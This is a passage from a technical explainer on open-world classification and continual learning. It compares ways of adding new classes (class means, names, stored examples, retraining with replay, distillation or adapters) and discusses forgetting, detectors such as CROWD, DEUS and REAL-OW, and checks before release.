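They tested NNO on a 1,000-class version of ImageNet, using hand-designed image features. In one experiment they learned the transformation from 50 classes, then added 50 at a time up to 200. In another they started with 200 classes and added 100 at a time up to 500. When the test had no unknown classes, NNO lost accuracy about as gradually as the ordinary classifier. With 500 known and 500 unknown classes, they report an improvement of almost 74% over the ordinary classifier.

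The ordinary classifier is a weak baseline here because it gets every unknown image wrong. A system that rejected everything would be right about half the time. To guard against scoring well just by rejecting images, Bendale and Boult treated some training classes as unknown and considered only values of τ that kept recall at 90% or more.

Learning the transformation took 15 hours with 50 classes and 22 hours with 200, while adding a class took only as long as computing an average. Both NNO and the ordinary classifier did better with the transformation learned from 200 classes, so a quick update depends on features already learned from varied data.

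The experiments also assumed perfect labels for every new class, so a detection mistake only made more work for the labellers. Bendale and Boult expect errors to compound if a system reuses its own outputs as labels.

### Adding stored examples or a name

An average is a poor summary of a class with two distinct looks. If the features of brown foxes centre on (7,2) and those of white foxes on (7,10), their mean is (7,6), where there may be no foxes. A nearest-neighbour rule that compares a pretrained network's features with those of stored examples handles both groups, but it is more sensitive to a mislabelled photograph.

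With a vision-language model, the owner can add the class by typing "fox". If the detector already uses "fox" as a negative name, the owner moves the word to the list of known names. This takes no photographs, but the model has to connect the word with the animal. The models that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested did this with varying success.

Adding a new name can also make the classifier mislabel inputs from an old class. If a fox-like dog has a similarity of 0.29 to "dog" and 0.30 to "fox", a temperature of 0.01 gives "dog" a probability of only 27%.

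Luo and colleagues' classifiers on frozen CLIP features suggest that examples may help when a category's name doesn't work. A team that has just confirmed that a group of photographs shows foxes can first test the name "fox" on those photographs, then store examples if the classifier mislabels too many.

### Why retraining causes forgetting

If none of these additions is accurate enough, the network itself has to learn the new class, but training it only on foxes makes it forget how to recognize dogs.

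Suppose a network's final layer classifies photographs as "dog" or "fox", and the earlier layers are frozen. A dog photograph has features (1,0) and a fox photograph has features (0.8,0.6). At first, the logit for "dog" exceeds the logit for "fox" by 4 on the dog photograph and by 3.2 on the fox photograph, so the network classifies both as dogs.

Training on the fox photograph changes the weights in proportion to the fox's features. The dot product of the two feature vectors is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, so whenever the gap on the fox photograph falls by 1, the gap on the dog photograph falls by 0.8.

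| Probability of "fox" for the fox | Probability of "dog" for the dog |
|---|---|
| 4% (before training) | 98% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 99% | 10% |

The features are sufficient, because some final-layer weights give both photographs the right label with 95% probability. Training on foxes alone doesn't push the classifier toward those weights, since a mistake on a dog adds nothing to the loss. If training also changes the earlier layers, the features of dogs shift too, and the old final-layer weights may no longer classify dogs correctly.

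### Replay, distillation and frozen features

Replay mixes stored examples of the old classes into the new training data, which restores the missing penalty. Distillation instead uses the old model's outputs as targets, so that the new model keeps giving similar answers about the old classes. Parmar and Thakur (2025), in *OpenCML*, combine the two for text:

loss = cross-entropy on all classes + distillation loss on the old classes.

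The memory holds a fixed number of examples, shared equally among the classes. If it has room for 250, each class gets 17 examples when there are 14 classes, but 12 when there are 20. The system keeps the examples most typical of their class, which probably leaves rare cases least protected against forgetting.

For distillation, the system softens the old model's probabilities by raising them to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. If the old model gives a fox 90% for "dog" and 10% for "cat", T = 2 turns these into 75% and 25%. The new model can still learn to answer "fox", as long as its softened probability for "dog" stays about three times that for "cat".

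Even with replay, designers have to choose how much to favour the new classes. *Looking Beyond the Known* (Majee, Gangrade and Iyer, 2025) shows this with CROWD, an object detector that replays stored images. One setting controls how strongly training separates known classes from possible unknown objects. The table gives CROWD's mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well it finds and labels objects, after it had learned 20 classes on top of 40 old ones.

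| Separation setting | Old classes | New classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.2 | 25.9 | 42.1 |
| 1.0 | 48.0 | 31.4 | 42.5 |
| 1.5 | 44.0 | 34.6 | 40.9 |

Between the top two rows, the overall score hardly changes while the new classes gain 5.5 points.

Heo, Park and Park (2026), in *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection*, try to reduce this conflict. Their detector, DEUS, divides its classifier into a part for old classes and a part for new ones, and computes an energy score from each. During replay, an extra loss of

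log(1 + exp(score from the wrong part − score from the right part))

penalises an old object that excites the new part, and the reverse. Scores of 3 from the right part and 1 from the wrong one give a loss of 0.13, while the opposite gives 2.13. After the last of four groups of classes, this loss had raised mAP from 48.1 to 50.5 on old classes and from 29.7 to 32.8 on new ones.

Replay isn't possible when the old images must be deleted after training, as a hospital may have to do. *REAL-OW* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps no old images. It freezes the pretrained weights and adds adapters, which are small trainable corrections. An adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + AB, where A and B are much smaller matrices. The method fixes B at random values and trains only A. If W is 256 × 256 and A is 256 × 10, that means training 2,560 numbers instead of 65,536.

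One set of adapters adjusts the general features, with distillation to limit drift. Each group of new classes gets its own set of adapters in the later layers. After the second group, adapters scored 57.9 on old classes and 38.5 on new ones, compared with 54.5 and 34.4 for replay on the same base detector. The adapter version started 1.6 points higher, so less forgetting explains only part of its lead on old classes.

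The next table compares the three systems on a benchmark that introduces 80 kinds of everyday object in four groups. OrthogonalDet is the 2024 detector that both CROWD and DEUS build on. Unknown recall is the share of unknown objects that the detector finds and marks as unknown.

| Detector | Stores old images | First group, before → after learning the second | Old / new classes after the fourth group | Unknown recall after the third group |
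|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrthogonalDet | Yes | 71.6 → 64.0 | 48.7 / 38.8 | 31.9% |
| CROWD | Yes | 73.5 → 64.9 | 49.8 / 43.0 | 49.6% |
| DEUS | Yes | 71.6 → 63.5 | 50.7 / 42.8 | 60.7% |
| REAL-OW | No | 76.9 → 71.5 | 49.7 / 39.3 | 33.3% |

Every detector lost between 5 and 9 points on the first group of classes when it learned the second. Some of that loss is forgetting and some is overlap with the new classes, but we can't tell from these figures how much is due to each. REAL-OW lost the least but found far fewer unknown objects than CROWD or DEUS. It also uses a different kind of network, so its smaller loss may not be due to the adapters alone. CROWD and DEUS improved mainly at finding unknown objects, and their final old-class scores are only 1 or 2 points above OrthogonalDet's.

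### Running the whole loop

These detectors find unknown objects and learn new classes, but the tests don't connect the two steps. The labels for each new group of classes come from the dataset's human annotations, whether or not the detector had detected those objects. In real use, an expert can label only objects that the system flags or that they happen to find.

*OpenHAIV* (Xiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) connects the steps and uses no labels for the new data. OpenCML does the same for text and also names the new classes automatically.

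| System | How it finds unknowns | How it groups them | Where new labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNO | Distance to class means | People | People |
| CROWD, DEUS, REAL-OW | The detector marks likely objects | No grouping | Human annotations |
| OpenHAIV | An OOD score | Clustering | The clusters |
| OpenCML | No class scores above 0.5 | Clustering | Keywords from the texts |

Xiang and colleagues trained a classifier to 91.3% accuracy on 94 classes of satellite and aerial images, then gave it an unlabelled mixture of those classes and 95 new ones. The table shows its accuracy in percent on all 189 classes afterwards, for three detectors and three ways of limiting forgetting. One of these ways, weight protection, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old classes.

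| Detector | Distillation | Weight protection | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 42.1 | 28.9 | 50.3 |
| Maximum logit | 44.1 | 29.8 | 51.3 |
| ViM | 43.5 | 31.3 | 33.8 |

For comparison, a classifier that never learned the new classes would keep its 91.3% accuracy on the old classes and score zero on the new ones. If test images are spread evenly over the classes, its overall accuracy would be 91.3 × 94/189 = 45.4%, which only two of the nine combinations beat.

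Xiang and colleagues attribute the decline to noise in the new classes, since some of the inputs the detector passes on may not be new. How well a remedy works also depends on the detector, so a team can't choose the best of each separately and assume they will work well together. Replay did far worse with ViM than with the other two detectors, even though ViM was the most accurate of the three on known classes, at 93.5%.

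A few human labels seem to help a lot here. In a separate experiment on the same images, Xiang and colleagues started with 109 classes and added the other 80 using five labelled images each, or 400 in total. The best method ended with 66.6% accuracy, an advantage of 15 points, though some of that may come from starting with 15 more classes and using different methods.

OpenCML's results are mixed. The last column of the next table gives the accuracy of a classifier that never learned the new classes, calculated as for the satellite images. All figures except the class counts are percentages.

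| Texts | Classes | Accuracy at the start | End, 250 stored texts | End, 1,500 stored texts | Never updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 14 → 20 | 89.6 | 42.5 | 54.7 | 62.7 |
| CLINC150 | 4 → 11 | 91.9 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 33.4 |
| StackOverflow | 3 → 9 | 90.0 | 66.7 | 71.3 | 30.0 |
| DBPedia | 5 → 11 | 91.0 | 51.3 | 59.1 | 41.3 |

Learning the new classes was worthwhile on three of the datasets, where they outnumbered the old ones. On Banking77, which had fewer new classes than old ones, the system would have done better if it hadn't updated its classifier. Most working classifiers are closer to the Banking77 case, with many established classes and a few new ones.

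The final step on Banking77 added a single class, and accuracy with 1,500 stored texts fell from 67.2% to 54.7%. Accuracy on the other 19 classes could be at most 54.7/0.95 = 57.6%, even if the system got every text in the new class wrong. Adding one class therefore lowered accuracy on the old classes by at least 9 points. Parmar and Thakur's average of 72.0% for this run makes the decline hard to see because it includes the 89.6% from before they added any classes.

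### How an early error reaches the new class

CROWD shows one way detection errors affect learning. It marks the ten regions of each image that look least like known objects or background, and trains on them as "unknown". On another version of the benchmark, after the model had learned the second group of classes, this step alone raised unknown recall from 26.3% to 54.1% but lowered mAP on known classes from 47.0 to 45.2. Adding another training loss raised mAP to 47.8. When Majee and colleagues marked 100 regions per image instead of ten, background got into the training data and mAP fell slightly below that of existing detectors.

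Poorly chosen examples can also distort a class average, even if their labels are correct. In the one-feature example, NNO rejects only the foxes above 7. Those foxes average 7.8 instead of 7, which moves the boundary with dogs from 5.5 to 5.9. If 40% of the group are dogs mislabeled as foxes, the average drops to 5.8 and the boundary to 4.9.

| Examples used for the fox average | Foxes labelled "fox" | Dogs labelled "fox" |
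|---|---|---|
| A random sample of foxes | 93% | 7% |
| Only the foxes that NNO rejected | 86% | 3% |
| 60% foxes and 40% dogs | 98% | 18% |

The impure group gives the best result on foxes, so testing only on the new class would lead a team to choose the worst data. The group of rejected foxes has the opposite problem, which a test using only rejected foxes would miss because they all lie well above the boundary. To correct it, a team can search past inputs that the system accepted as dogs, have people check the ones closest to the fox average, and recompute the average with the foxes they find.

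### Checks before release

The old and new versions of the classifier should be tested on the same held-out inputs, with accuracy reported separately for each class. Overall accuracy can hide a large drop in one class. If a classifier has 100 equally common classes and accuracy on dogs alone falls from 97% to 81%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.16 points. An overall score can also hide poor results on the new class. When researchers added one class to a detector that knew 19, REAL-OW had a higher overall mAP than CROWD (77.3 versus 74.2) but scored lower on the new class (60.7 versus 75.3).

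The wrong labels help to identify the cause. If most of the newly misclassified dog images are labeled "fox", the classes overlap or the fox examples include dogs. If the images are spread over many labels, forgetting is more likely.

**Purity of the new class.** People can check a random sample of the group before the classifier learns from it. If 45 of 50 photographs show foxes, purity is about 90%, give or take 8 points. A sample from the middle of the group would overstate purity, because mistakes tend to collect at the edges. If the check misses low purity, the classifier will later identify foxes accurately but mislabel more dogs as foxes.

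The OOD threshold needs recalibrating after a class is added, because the new class changes the scores of even unrelated inputs. Suppose an input has logits of (2,1,0) and the new class adds a fourth logit of 1. The largest softmax probability falls from 0.67 to 0.53, while the energy score rises from 2.41 to 2.63. With an unchanged threshold, the softmax baseline will raise more false alarms and the energy score will miss more unknowns. Distances to class means behave like the energy score. With τ = 3, adding the fox average at 7 raises the upper limit of the accepted range from 7 to 10, so a wolf at 8.5 that NNO used to reject now gets the label "fox".

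The team therefore has to set the threshold again on held-out inputs that include foxes. It should also take the foxes out of its test set of unknowns. Otherwise the test will count every correctly labelled fox as a miss.

**A way to undo the addition.** If the new category is stored as a class mean, a name or a set of examples, the team can delete that entry. It can also reverse an update to an existing mean if it has kept the added example and the count. For example, removing 8.2 from a mean of 4.2 over 21 examples gives (21 × 4.2 − 8.2)/20 = 4. Retraining a network can't be reversed by subtraction, so the team needs to keep the old weights, along with their class list and threshold. Removing REAL-OW's newest class-specific adapters would only partly restore the old detector, because training also changed the general adapters that all classes share.

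Restoring the old version doesn't correct the labels that the new one has already assigned. If the system stores its predictions, it should also record which version made each one, so that the team can find the incorrect fox labels and remove them before the next round of training.
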